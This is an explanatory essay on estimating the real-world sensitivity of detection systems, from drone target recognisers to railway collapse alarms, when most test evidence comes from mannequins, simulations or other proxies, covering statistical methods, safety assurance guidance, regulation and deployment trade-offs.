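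Developers can use physics to judge which changes to a target are easy to make. Nobody can stop a large steel shell from responding to a magnetic field, but a crew can weld a metal cage onto a tank in an afternoon, which could considerably alter its radar image at a wavelength of 3 cm. This should affect a recogniser that relies on the tank's overall size less than one that relies on the turret's edges. Developers can test likely changes in a simulator in advance, but only the ones they think of.

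### Footage from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more real cases than any test range could. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022 from more than 15,000 crews. With this footage, developers who want to recognise Russian vehicles from a small drone's camera have much less need for actors, mock-ups and rendered tanks. The footage contains smoke, mud, damaged vehicles and improvised armour that a staging team might never have thought to include.

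Ukraine's own developers benefit most from combat footage because they receive more of it every day. They can retrain a detector when Russian crews change their camouflage, then try it against the same opponent. In January 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its combat data, according to Reuters. But allied developers may get the same images later, and without feedback from the front they will find it harder to tell when the images are out of date.

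Ordinary drone video is much less useful to developers who work with other kinds of sensor. It doesn't record how a vehicle reflects microwaves, which matters for radar recognition, or how a missile's plume looks in the ultraviolet, which matters for missile warning. These developers need recordings from their own kind of sensor, labelled with the target's distance, angle and type.

The footage is also selective because drone crews film what they have noticed. A vehicle that nobody spotted either doesn't appear or appears without a label. A detector could therefore find 95% of the labelled vehicles and still miss most of the hidden ones. Interviews with prisoners, later ground searches or images from another sensor could reveal some of the missed vehicles. Without such checks, the footage is better for training a detector and counting its mistakes on visible targets than for measuring its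 true sensitivity.

For a war elsewhere, the Ukrainian footage is real data from another setting, like the falls of patients with a rare disease. Much of it shows Soviet-designed vehicles in flat farmland, along tree lines and in ruined towns. Footage of a different army in jungle, desert or at sea would show different equipment, backgrounds and habits. There seems to be no public test of how well detectors trained on the Ukrainian footage work in another theatre. The forest detector described earlier is a discouraging example, because it performed far worse in summer when trained only on winter images, even though the country and opponent were the same.

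Some of what a detector learns should still carry over. Vehicles everywhere have wheels or tracks, emit hot exhaust and can be partly hidden by smoke. A network trained on millions of real frames showing these features probably needs fewer new examples than one trained only on renderings. A developer preparing for another theatre could start with the Ukrainian footage, then add renderings of the local vehicles and a modest number of real images of the local terrain. To check whether this worked, the developer would still have to stage a test there, with borrowed or imitation vehicles and a team trying to hide them.

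## Estimating real performance from many proxy trials and few real cases

Ukraine's developers have had thousands of real cases, but most developers never get that many. They may have only a handful, plus hundreds of proxy trials, and have to estimate sensitivity from both.

In an invented example, a company sells a camera alarm for people who collapse on railway platforms. Its engineers lay mannequins on platforms 200 times, and the alarm detects 190 of them (95%). During the alarm's first year at four stations, eight passengers collapse and it detects six (75%). The railway wants to keep the alarm only if it detects at least 90% of real collapses, a standard it meets with the mannequins but not with the passengers.

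### Sampling error and proxy bias

Both percentages could be wrong by chance because of sampling error. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from 91.0% to 97.6% for the mannequins and from 34.9% to 96.8% for the passengers, so an alarm that detects only about a third of collapses could have caught six of these eight by luck. In the 2012 comparison, the best-balanced algorithm detected 24 of 29 real falls, which still gives a wide interval, from 64% to 94%.

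More trials reduce sampling error. If the alarm detected 1,900 of 2,000 mannequins, the interval would narrow to about 94% to 96%. But that interval is for mannequins. It leaves out the proxy bias, which is the detector's sensitivity to proxies minus its sensitivity to real cases. When a developer uses the proxy result as an estimate of real sensitivity, the average squared error is:

mean squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/m

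Here b is the proxy bias, p is the sensitivity to proxies and m is the number of proxy trials. With a bias of 10 percentage points and a p of 95%, the two terms are about equal after five trials. After 200 trials, sampling error makes up about 2% of the total error, so more mannequin trials would barely reduce the total.

Pooling the two kinds of trial doesn't solve this, because the result mostly reflects the mannequins. The alarm detected 196 of the 208 mannequins and passengers, or 94%, but only 4% of the 208 were passengers. Medical researchers have the same problem when they add outside patients to a small trial. In simulations with about 100 trial patients, *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) found that the bias grew as more outside patients were added, and advised against letting them greatly outnumber the trial's own patients.

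The intervals above also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the engineers used ten spots and laid a mannequin in each 20 times. If results from the same spot have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 trials contain about as much information as 19 independent ones.

### Trials without a miss

If a detector has missed none of n cases, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this calculation to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it the rule of three and trace it to papers from the early 1980s.

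The rule of three comes from the chance of no misses in n independent trials, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the miss rate is q. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. A detector that finds 60 mannequins out of 60 could therefore still have a miss rate of 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 trials without a miss.

For small samples, the exact calculation is better. If the platform alarm had detected all eight passengers, the rule would give a limit of 37.5% on the miss rate, while the exact limit is 31%, so even a perfect first year would have been compatible with a sensitivity as low as 69%. To show 90% sensitivity from real cases alone, the alarm would have to detect 29 collapses in a row, which would take more than three and a half years at eight a year. With one miss, the test would require 46 collapses in total, or almost six years.

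### Counting a mannequin as a fraction of a person

It seems reckless to give 200 mannequin trials the same weight as 200 real passengers, but wasteful to ignore them. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed a compromise for researchers with data from an earlier, similar study. Their Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the new data arrive. They build this prior from the old data, but first raise the likelihood of those data to a power a between 0 and 1. They call the result a power prior.

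For detections and misses, this amounts to counting each proxy trial as a fraction a of a real one. If every sensitivity is equally plausible at the outset (a uniform prior), the platform alarm's estimated sensitivity is:

estimate = (1 + 6 + 190a) ÷ (2 + 8 + 200a)

The uniform prior contributes the 1 and the 2, because it has the same effect as one extra detection and one extra miss.

| Weight a | Mannequin trials count as | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval | Probability that sensitivity is at least 90% |
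|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 real cases | 0.70 | 40% to 93% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 20 real cases | 0.87 | 73% to 96% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 40 real cases | 0.90 | 80% to 97% | 55% |
| 1 | 200 real cases | 0.94 | 90% to 97% | 98% |

Every row has the same detections and misses, but the probability that the alarm meets the railway's requirement ranges from 5% to 98%.

Ibrahim and Chen allow the weight a to be estimated from the data by giving it its own prior distribution. In the platform example, however, the data provide little evidence about the weight, even though the choice matters a great deal. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the usual normalised version of the method moves the average weight only from 0.50 to about 0.42. Six detections in eight are only about three times as probable under the best-fitting weight, roughly 0.02, as under full weight.

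More data would help less than one might expect. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that a weight on the old data with a uniform prior would still average only 0.60 if the old and new results agreed perfectly and the new sample grew without limit. The paper also analyses two real trials of an antibiotic, in which 214 of 302 patients (70.9%) and 193 of 270 (71.5%) had the same outcome, and the distribution of the weight hardly changed. Agreement can't push the weight to one, although strong disagreement can push it towards zero. Pawel and colleagues suggest this is because there are only two datasets, however many patients each contains, and one comparison gives little information about how much such datasets tend to differ.

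The weight can change the conclusion of a real study too. Ibrahim and Chen analysed an AIDS drug trial with 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823 as the old data. They tried five priors for the weight. The 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero under four of them, but not under the one that gave the old trial the most weight. They recommend trying several priors, including some that give the old data little weight.

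The FDA, the US drug regulator, takes a similar view in draft guidance from January 2026. It asks companies to justify in advance how much outside data they will use, and suggests comparing the result with an analysis that uses none. It also notes that results depend more on the prior when the sample is small. For a detector, fixing the weight in advance would at least stop a developer from choosing a weight that gives a pass after seeing the six detections.

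### How much bias would reverse the decision

A tipping-point analysis finds how large the weight or the bias would have to be to change the decision. People who can't estimate the actual value may still be able to judge whether it is that large.

For the platform alarm, the estimate is exactly 0.90 at the tipping weight of 0.2. A railway using this estimate to decide should keep the alarm only if it thinks a mannequin trial is worth at least a fifth of a real collapse. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) uses a related measure for clinical trials, the weight on the outside data after the new results are in. In one analysis, the conclusion changed at a weight of about 0.48.

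Many people will find it easier to judge the size of a bias than to choose a weight. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) adds the same amount to every outside measurement and reruns the analysis to find the smallest shift that changes a conclusion. The equivalent for the platform alarm is to give the mannequins full weight and then change some of their detections to misses. Changing eight of the 190 detections lowers the estimate from 0.94 to 0.90, so the decision reverses if the alarm is just 4 percentage points better at detecting mannequins than passengers.

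A bias of 4 points is easy to believe. The observed difference was 20 points, and in the comparison of fall alarms, average sensitivity was 34 points lower on real falls than on staged ones. The eight passenger cases don't prove a bias, since even if mannequins and passengers were equally easy to detect, at least two of the 12 misses would involve passengers about 7% of the time. But the railway would have to be confident that the bias is below 4 points, and eight cases are too few for that.

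The same data could be enough if the railway needed only 70% sensitivity. The tipping bias would then be 25 points, and the railway might reasonably decide that the bias from its mannequins is smaller than that.

### Correcting the bias with pairs

Paired trials can estimate the bias instead of leaving it to judgement. Suppose the engineers return to the place of each collapse and lay a mannequin there in the same position, at the same time of day. The alarm detects seven of these eight mannequins (87.5%), compared with 95% of the other 200. This suggests that the passengers happened to collapse in slightly harder places than average, so their 75% may be a little too low. The corrected estimate is:

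estimate = ȳ + β(x̄_N − x̄_n)

- ȳ is the average real result in the n pairs, counting a detection as 1 and a miss as 0.
- x̄_n is the average proxy result in the same pairs.
- x̄_N is the average result in the N additional proxy trials.
- β sets how much of the correction to apply.

With β at 1, the estimate is 0.75 + (0.95 − 0.875) = 0.825. A constant proxy bias does not affect the estimate, because if the mannequins were 10 points easier to detect everywhere, both proxy averages would rise by 10 points and their difference would stay the same.

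With β fixed at 1, this is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which researchers developed for combining a few careful measurements with many cheap predictions. The method of control variates is older and chooses the β that gives the most precise estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β its variance is:

variance = (s²/n)(1 − r²N/(n + N))

Here s² is the variance of individual real results, n is the number of pairs, N is the number of additional proxy trials, and r is the correlation between the real and proxy results within pairs. Without proxies, the variance would be s²/n, so the second bracket shows how much the proxies help.

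The gain depends mainly on r. With a correlation of 0.5 and a very large N, the bracket is 0.75, so 30 real trials give the precision of about 40. With a correlation of 0.9, they give the precision of about 158. If r is zero, even a million mannequin trials add nothing. For r to be high, the alarm has to miss the mannequin in the places where it misses the person, and a high detection rate on mannequins doesn't guarantee this.

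The correction works only if the real cases are a fair sample of the events the detector will face and the additional proxy trials cover the same mixture of situations as the pairs. If the engineers laid their 200 mannequins wherever the platform was clear, the 95% partly reflects their choice of easy spots. Raising the passengers' 75% to match it would then introduce a new bias.

The developer also has to estimate the best β from the same few pairs, which can make the result worse than using the real data alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when this happens. For normally distributed data and unlimited proxies, the method helps only if r is above 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.19 for 30 pairs and 0.41 for eight. If the developer estimates β on each half of the pairs and applies it to the other half, the threshold for eight pairs rises to 0.71. Without this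 split, the estimate is slightly biased and its intervals tend to be too narrow.

Detections and misses aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only rough guides for the platform alarm. But eight pairs clearly can't establish the correlation. The alarm missed one mannequin, and r is 0.65 if that mannequin lay where the alarm had also missed a passenger, but −0.22 if it lay where the alarm had detected the passenger.

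Fixing β at 1 avoids having to estimate it, but then poor or too few proxies can increase the number of real cases needed. In a deforestation example, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) deliberately used a weak prediction model and needed 40 real data points to reach a conclusion that took 35 without the predictions. In a protein example with too few additional predictions, the method needed 869 real data points instead of 652.

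### Robots, cars and missing pairs

Engineers have recently started using these methods to test robots and vehicles. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. To estimate how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and rebuilt each in a simulator from a single photograph. Each analysis used 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, plus up to 700 others tested only in simulation.

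The correlation was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for an equally narrow interval. The formula above gives a saving of almost half. The difference probably comes from fixing β at 1 and using intervals with guaranteed coverage for small samples. Badithela and colleagues were wary of the standard control-variate intervals, which in their tests contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

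A second robot model, trained on several objects, gave a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of over 20%. When the researchers left out its hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The additional simulated objects came from a different collection and were filtered to resemble the real ones, so the guarantee depends on how well that filtering worked.

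Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker Nvidia, had much better pairs. Their simulator reconstructs drives recorded by a real car. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, which cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

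Luo and colleagues had less success with their four-legged robot. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated errors in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model to predict real errors from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They describe the benefit as equivalent to 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. Based on the variances they report, the overall gain was about 6%.

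*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of paired estimate to robot arms, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

Developers of emergency alarms seldom have such pairs, because nobody can repeat a passenger's heart attack and few records of one include enough detail to lay out a matching mannequin. Pairs are easier to collect for a robot, which can try to pick up the same toy repeatedly, or a car, which records thousands of ordinary drives. The most important emergencies may also go unrecorded. If someone collapses behind a kiosk and neither the alarm nor a bystander notices, the engineers won't know to put a mannequin there, so the pairs will contain too many easy cases.

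Pairing mannequins with volunteers is much easier, but the corrected estimate then applies to volunteers, and the step from patient to real casualty is still missing. Even good pairs wouldn't make up for a lack of real cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight passengers would give an estimate about as precise as eleven would without pairing.

### Proxies that are harder than reality

A developer may not need to know the size of the bias if its direction is certain. Suppose the engineers had used small mannequins in grey clothes, half hidden under benches, and the alarm still detected 190 of 200. If these mannequins are at least as hard to detect as real passengers, real sensitivity is probably 91% or more, and the railway can keep the alarm.

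If the hidden mannequins are harder to detect than real collapses, the alarm's detection rate on them is a lower bound on its rate for real collapses. A high rate can show that the alarm is good enough, but a low rate can't show that it isn't, because an alarm that detects just 60% of the mannequins might still detect 95% of real collapses. If the mannequins are far too hard to detect, the bound is too low to be useful.

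It is difficult to know whether a proxy is harder to detect than the real case. We can sometimes work it out from physics. For example, a metal detector that alarms above a fixed voltage will find a shell more easily than a pipe if the shell gives a stronger signal at the same depth and angle. We can't rank targets so simply for a neural network, which might detect a small grey mannequin more easily than a large man because it has learned to recognise plastic hands.

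Paired trials offer a more general check. The important pairs are those in which the detector finds the proxy but misses the person. If q is the share of situations in which that happens, then:

real sensitivity ≥ proxy sensitivity − q

Suppose the engineers test 30 volunteers and 30 hidden mannequins in matching positions, and in no pair does the alarm detect the mannequin but miss the volunteer. By the rule of three, q could still be as high as 10%. Subtracting this from the lower limit of 91% gives a bound of 81%, which is too low for the railway. About 300 such pairs would reduce the upper limit on q to 1%. The bound would apply only to volunteers, unless there was good reason to think real casualties are no harder to detect.

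Even a few real cases can cast doubt on a claim that a proxy is harder than reality. In the original example, the alarm detected 95% of the mannequins and 75% of the passengers. The sample of passengers is tiny, but it gives the engineers no reason to think those mannequins were harder to detect. A proxy that is harder in one way may also leave out another difficulty. Hiding a mannequin under a bench doesn't test whether the alarm can detect someone who collapses in a crowd or slumps in a seat.

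### Why most alarms can be false

High sensitivity doesn't mean that an alarm is usually right when it goes off. That also depends on how rare the emergency is:

share of alarms that are true = sE ÷ (sE + F)

Here s is the sensitivity, E is the number of emergencies in a period and F is the number of false alarms in the same period.

Suppose the platform alarm raises one false alarm a day at each of the four stations. If the system makes one decision a minute at each station, its specificity is 99.93%. At 75% sensitivity, it raises 1,460 false alarms and six true ones over a year, so about one alarm in 244 is true. If it detected passengers as reliably as it detects mannequins, at 95% sensitivity, it would raise 7.6 true alarms in an average year, and one in 193 would be true. That improvement could save a life, but staff would hardly notice a difference in how often the alarm was right.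 Reducing false alarms to one a month at each station would make about one alarm in nine true, even at 75% sensitivity.

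## Deciding on deployment when most evidence comes from proxies

The platform alarm's manufacturer wants to advertise that it "detects 95% of casualties". That figure comes from the mannequin trials, which support only a much narrower claim. The railway needs a claim that matches the tests before it decides how far to trust the alarm.

### Rewriting the claim

With a few more invented details, an accurate version might read:

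> Version 3.2 of the alarm, with colour cameras 4 m above the platform, responded within 20 seconds to 190 of 200 placements of one clothed adult mannequin. The mannequin lay in full view on empty, lit platforms at four stations, in dry weather. Over the following year, the same version responded to six of the eight passengers known to have collapsed. It raised about one false alarm per station per day.

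Readers can use the counts to work out how uncertain each rate is. The claim should include the false-alarm rate because a detector that goes off constantly can find every casualty. The word "known" is there because the alarm and the staff may both have missed some collapses.

Getting from this statement back to "detects 95% of casualties" takes at least five further premises:

1. The 200 placements give a reliable rate for this mannequin. They may not if the engineers kept returning to the same ten spots.
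2. A person is as easy to detect as the mannequin in the same place and position. The tipping-point analysis showed that a difference of four percentage points would reverse the railway's decision.
3. Real collapses happen in the conditions that the engineers tested, and in similar proportions. Crowds, rain and pillars all count against this.
4. "Casualty" means what the engineers staged. Someone who slumps on a bench or falls onto the track is a casualty too.
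5. The installed system is the one they tested, with the same software, threshold and camera angles.

The company can check the first and last premises cheaply. Ambulance records could help check the third and fourth, because they may show where and when people collapsed. The second is the hardest to check, since it requires evidence from real casualties or a good physical argument.

Buyers may also make the separate assumption that detection leads to rescue. A true alert can get lost while people are relaying it, as the cancellation of an alert did at Kenwood High School.

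### What AMLAS requires of the data

Researchers at the University of York set out a method for arguing that a trained model is safe enough in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work down to the model and its data, giving evidence at each step. They have to write data requirements covering four properties:

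- Relevance is how closely the data match the setting where the model will work. Pictures from a hand-held camera may be irrelevant to a camera 4 m up.
- Completeness is how much of the range of conditions the data cover. AMLAS gives the example of 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. It accepts that most practical systems can't cover everything.
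- Accuracy includes whether the labels are right. Staged events do well here, because the engineers know where they put the mannequin. Records of real events can be much worse, like the staff reports in the Japanese care home.
- Balance is the mix of examples. A dataset with equal numbers of casualties and bystanders can still be unbalanced if all the casualties are young men.

AMLAS permits proxies when real data would be too dangerous or expensive to collect, but developers must record and justify the compromise. If they use a simulator, they must identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences are "not material in the construction of a safe system". AMLAS sets no numerical threshold for "material", and for a rare emergency, showing this may require the real cases that the developers lack. Engineers of buried steel pipes can use physics in place of those cases, but neural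 network developers usually have to persuade a reviewer.

The method also requires a separate team to gather verification data meant to make the model fail, and to keep that data hidden from the developers. For the platform alarm, the team might place a mannequin half behind a bench in the rain, with commuters walking past. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they can't give the detection rate for ordinary collapses because the testers deliberately chose hard cases.

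### European law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it triages emergency patients, dispatches emergency services or prioritises emergency calls. A robot that ranks casualties for an ambulance crew should count as high-risk. A harbour camera that alerts a guard when someone falls in probably doesn't, although a detector can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products.

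The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use a triage robot without complying with the Act, but the Act would apply if an ambulance service bought the same robot.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, work out how to address them, and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. "Sufficiently" has no numerical definition, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same 200 mannequins are representative enough.

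Developers may also meet the standard by combining datasets, which helps when one has realistic injuries and another has realistic pulses. But a triage system could then pass using moulage for the wounds and intensive-care records for the vital signs, even though no example in either dataset shows a bleeding person with that person's own pulse.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include triage, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

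### Defence rules

US defence rules address stand-ins more directly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers any physical, mathematical or digital representation that supplies official test results in place of required live data. On a plain reading, that includes dummy tanks as well as simulators.

Someone other than the developer, usually the operational test agency, must accredit the stand-in, or formally accept it for a particular use. The agency can accredit it only for conditions in which testers have validated it, and they must not validate it with the data used to build it. The agency sets the acceptable uncertainty for each project in an accreditation plan, which it writes at the start. The manual gives no general figure.

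The manual also distinguishes random error from systematic error, such as proxy bias. Testers must estimate both, even without live data for comparison, and may use a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from educated guesses. A rough estimate of the bias is better than none, but a number in a report can look more reliable than the guess behind it. The Department of Defense warns that a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation, but doesn't specify when.

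For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds an independent test set that developers never see. It must represent operational conditions and include unfamiliar examples, but it may consist of real data, synthetic data or both. A wholly synthetic test set could comply, as long as the test plan identified it as synthetic. Testers define their own criteria for an adequate test. One suggested measure, how closely the test data match the operational environment, has the same weaknesses as other measures of distance between datasets.

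CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that an AI system's scores on technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

Neither manual seems to have been replaced. Both still appeared without amendments in the renamed Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026. The AI manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

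Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). The ministry has not released the second part, a risk assessment toolkit, to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a defence research project. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the toolkit limits the use of unrepresentative data.

The permitted gap between a detector's performance on mannequins and on people should depend on how far the detector exceeds its target. A five-point drop matters much less for an alarm that finds 99% of mannequins and needs to find 80% of people than for one that only just meets its target. ISO's pool standards set a pass mark of 80% for staged tests but don't specify how much worse a system may perform with real swimmers. Whoever accepts the system therefore has to choose a limit, and should write it down before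 seeing the results.

### Limiting harm and collecting real cases

The railway could start by using the alarm only where the engineers tested it, on lit platforms in clear view of a camera. This avoids some of the conditions known to be missing from the test data, but it provides no new evidence about sensitivity, and people still collapse elsewhere. If 40% of collapses happen in the permitted conditions and the alarm detects 90% of those, it detects 36% of all collapses. Staff also need to know these limits, because someone who hears that the station has an alarm may assume that it covers the stairs.

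Another option is silent running, in which the alarm records its decisions without alerting anyone and staff carry on as before. A few weeks of this would expose false alarms, broken cameras and lost connections. Because staff never hear the alarm, they can't come to rely on it, so their own performance remains a fair comparison.

Suppose that over three years staff notice 20 collapses, the silent alarm detects 18, and 15 are on both lists. The alarm detected 75% of the collapses that staff noticed, and three that they missed. If staff and alarm miss people independently, the total is about 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24, so both missed about one person. But their misses probably aren't independent, because a passenger behind a kiosk is hard for either to see, so the true total could be higher. Running the alarm silently also can't show how staff would respond to a live one.

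There is also an ethical problem, because the log may show that the alarm detected a passenger whom nobody helped. The railway could have the system release its alert if no one has responded after two minutes. Staff and alarm would still work separately for long enough to compare them, but two minutes would be far too long in a swimming pool.

Once the alarm is live, keeping people on watch protects at least some of the casualties it misses. ISO warns pool operators against treating a detection system as a reason to have fewer lifeguards. Watchers also reveal misses that the alarm can't report, except those they overlook themselves. A person who only reviews alerts is a much weaker safeguard, because they can cancel false alarms but never see a casualty who didn't trigger an alert.

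To learn from real events, the railway has to save raw sensor recordings using a trigger that doesn't depend on the alarm, because an archive of only what the alarm flagged would contain no misses. Cameras could hold the last ten minutes in memory and save them whenever someone presses an emergency button or calls an ambulance to the station. The archive would still leave out collapses that nobody reported, and its recordings would be sensitive because they show people in medical emergencies.

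Engineers can reuse each real case by replaying its raw recording through every new version of the software. But at eight collapses a year, one railway would need five years to collect 40 cases, and detecting 30 of them would still leave a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87% for the detection rate. Ten similar railways could collect 40 in six months if they pooled their recordings, as fall researchers did in the FARSEEING collection. I think pooling would help the field more than another thousand mannequin trials.

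Near misses are more common than accidents. A recording of a person who stumbles at the edge of a quay and steps back shows an unplanned stumble, which a volunteer's jump does not. But it does not show a fall into the water, and people who recover their balance may be younger or more sober than those who fall in.

After every miss, engineers should check whether the person was in view, whether the software located a body, how close the score came to the threshold, and whether an alert reached anyone. They can then lay a mannequin in the same place. If the system detects the mannequin, the proxy may be too easy, but if it misses the mannequin too, the position or the lighting may be the cause. They should also review successful detections, because the alarm might be responding to the crowd kneeling around a casualty and only go off once help has arrived.

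A single missed casualty isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and fixing that failure may achieve less than it seems to. AMLAS warns that developers can always find a model that avoids one particular failure without being robust to similar ones. Once they have trained on a recording, they need different cases to test the fix. The Department of Defense requires testers to support reverting to an earlier version if a fielded system starts to perform badly, and to enable early detection of changes in the incoming data. Both requirements are sensible, but a system can miss casualties from its first day even if the incoming data never changes.

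### Should an unproved alarm go live?

Supporters of early deployment argue that an imperfect detector can save lives where there is no detector. On an unattended quay at night, a camera that detects half of all falls gives half the victims a chance they didn't have before. If the alarm works, waiting for proof also means that people die whom it would have saved. For the platform alarm, proof from real cases alone would take years.

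Human watchers are also a lower standard for comparison than they may seem. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many such misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so the effect may depend on the task. Still, lifeguards and platform workers look for emergencies far rarer than one case in a hundred.

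Opponents worry that people will rely on an alarm whose sensitivity nobody has established. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator while an automatic system looked for engine faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The problem largely disappeared when watching for faults was their only task. This suggests that platform staff who also sell tickets and answer questions may be more prone to complacency than a lifeguard who only watches the water.

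In a breast screening study by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), 20 professional film readers examined mammograms with computer prompts, and 19 others examined the same images without them. The readers with prompts detected fewer cancers, especially among those the computer had failed to mark. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of computer errors, so the study is better evidence that relying on prompts can cause misses than of how many misses it causes in normal use.

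False alarms have the opposite effect because people stop responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that many people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If platform staff responded that way to an alarm that is right once in 244 times, a live system would be almost useless, whatever its sensitivity.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. This supports arguments both for and against deployment, because an unreliable aid can do harm but one that is far from perfect can still help. The 70% figure is not a pass mark for a drowning detector, because most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with frequent events, and reliability in those tasks includes false alarms as well as misses.

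Much of the disagreement comes down to who is watching already. If staff and alarm miss people independently, then:

share of emergencies found = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − s)

Here v is the share of collapses that staff notice by themselves while the alarm is in use, and s is the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose staff noticed 60% of collapses before the railway installed the alarm. If they stay equally attentive and the alarm's sensitivity is 75%, the share found rises to 90%. Even if they stopped looking altogether, it would still rise to 75%.

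However, the passenger results are also compatible with a sensitivity of only 35%. At that level, attentive staff and the alarm together find 74% of collapses. The alarm does net harm if the share of collapses that staff notice falls below about 38%. If the railway removes the staff, the alarm alone finds only 35%.

This makes early deployment much easier to defend as an addition than as a replacement for staff. Where nobody is watching, the alarm can't make anyone less vigilant, although it may still take money from railings or ladders, and swimmers may take more risks if they believe a camera is protecting them. An operator that plans to cut staff needs good evidence that the alarm detects more real emergencies than the staff do, and mannequin trials alone can't provide that.

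Mannequins could help measure how much staff rely on the alarm, though. The railway could lay one on a platform at unannounced times, before and after the alarm goes live, with the alarm set to ignore it. Suppose staff notice 60% of the mannequins before and 45% after. If real collapses show the same drop, then even with an alarm sensitivity of 35%, the staff and alarm would together find about 64%, slightly more than the 60% staff found before the alarm.
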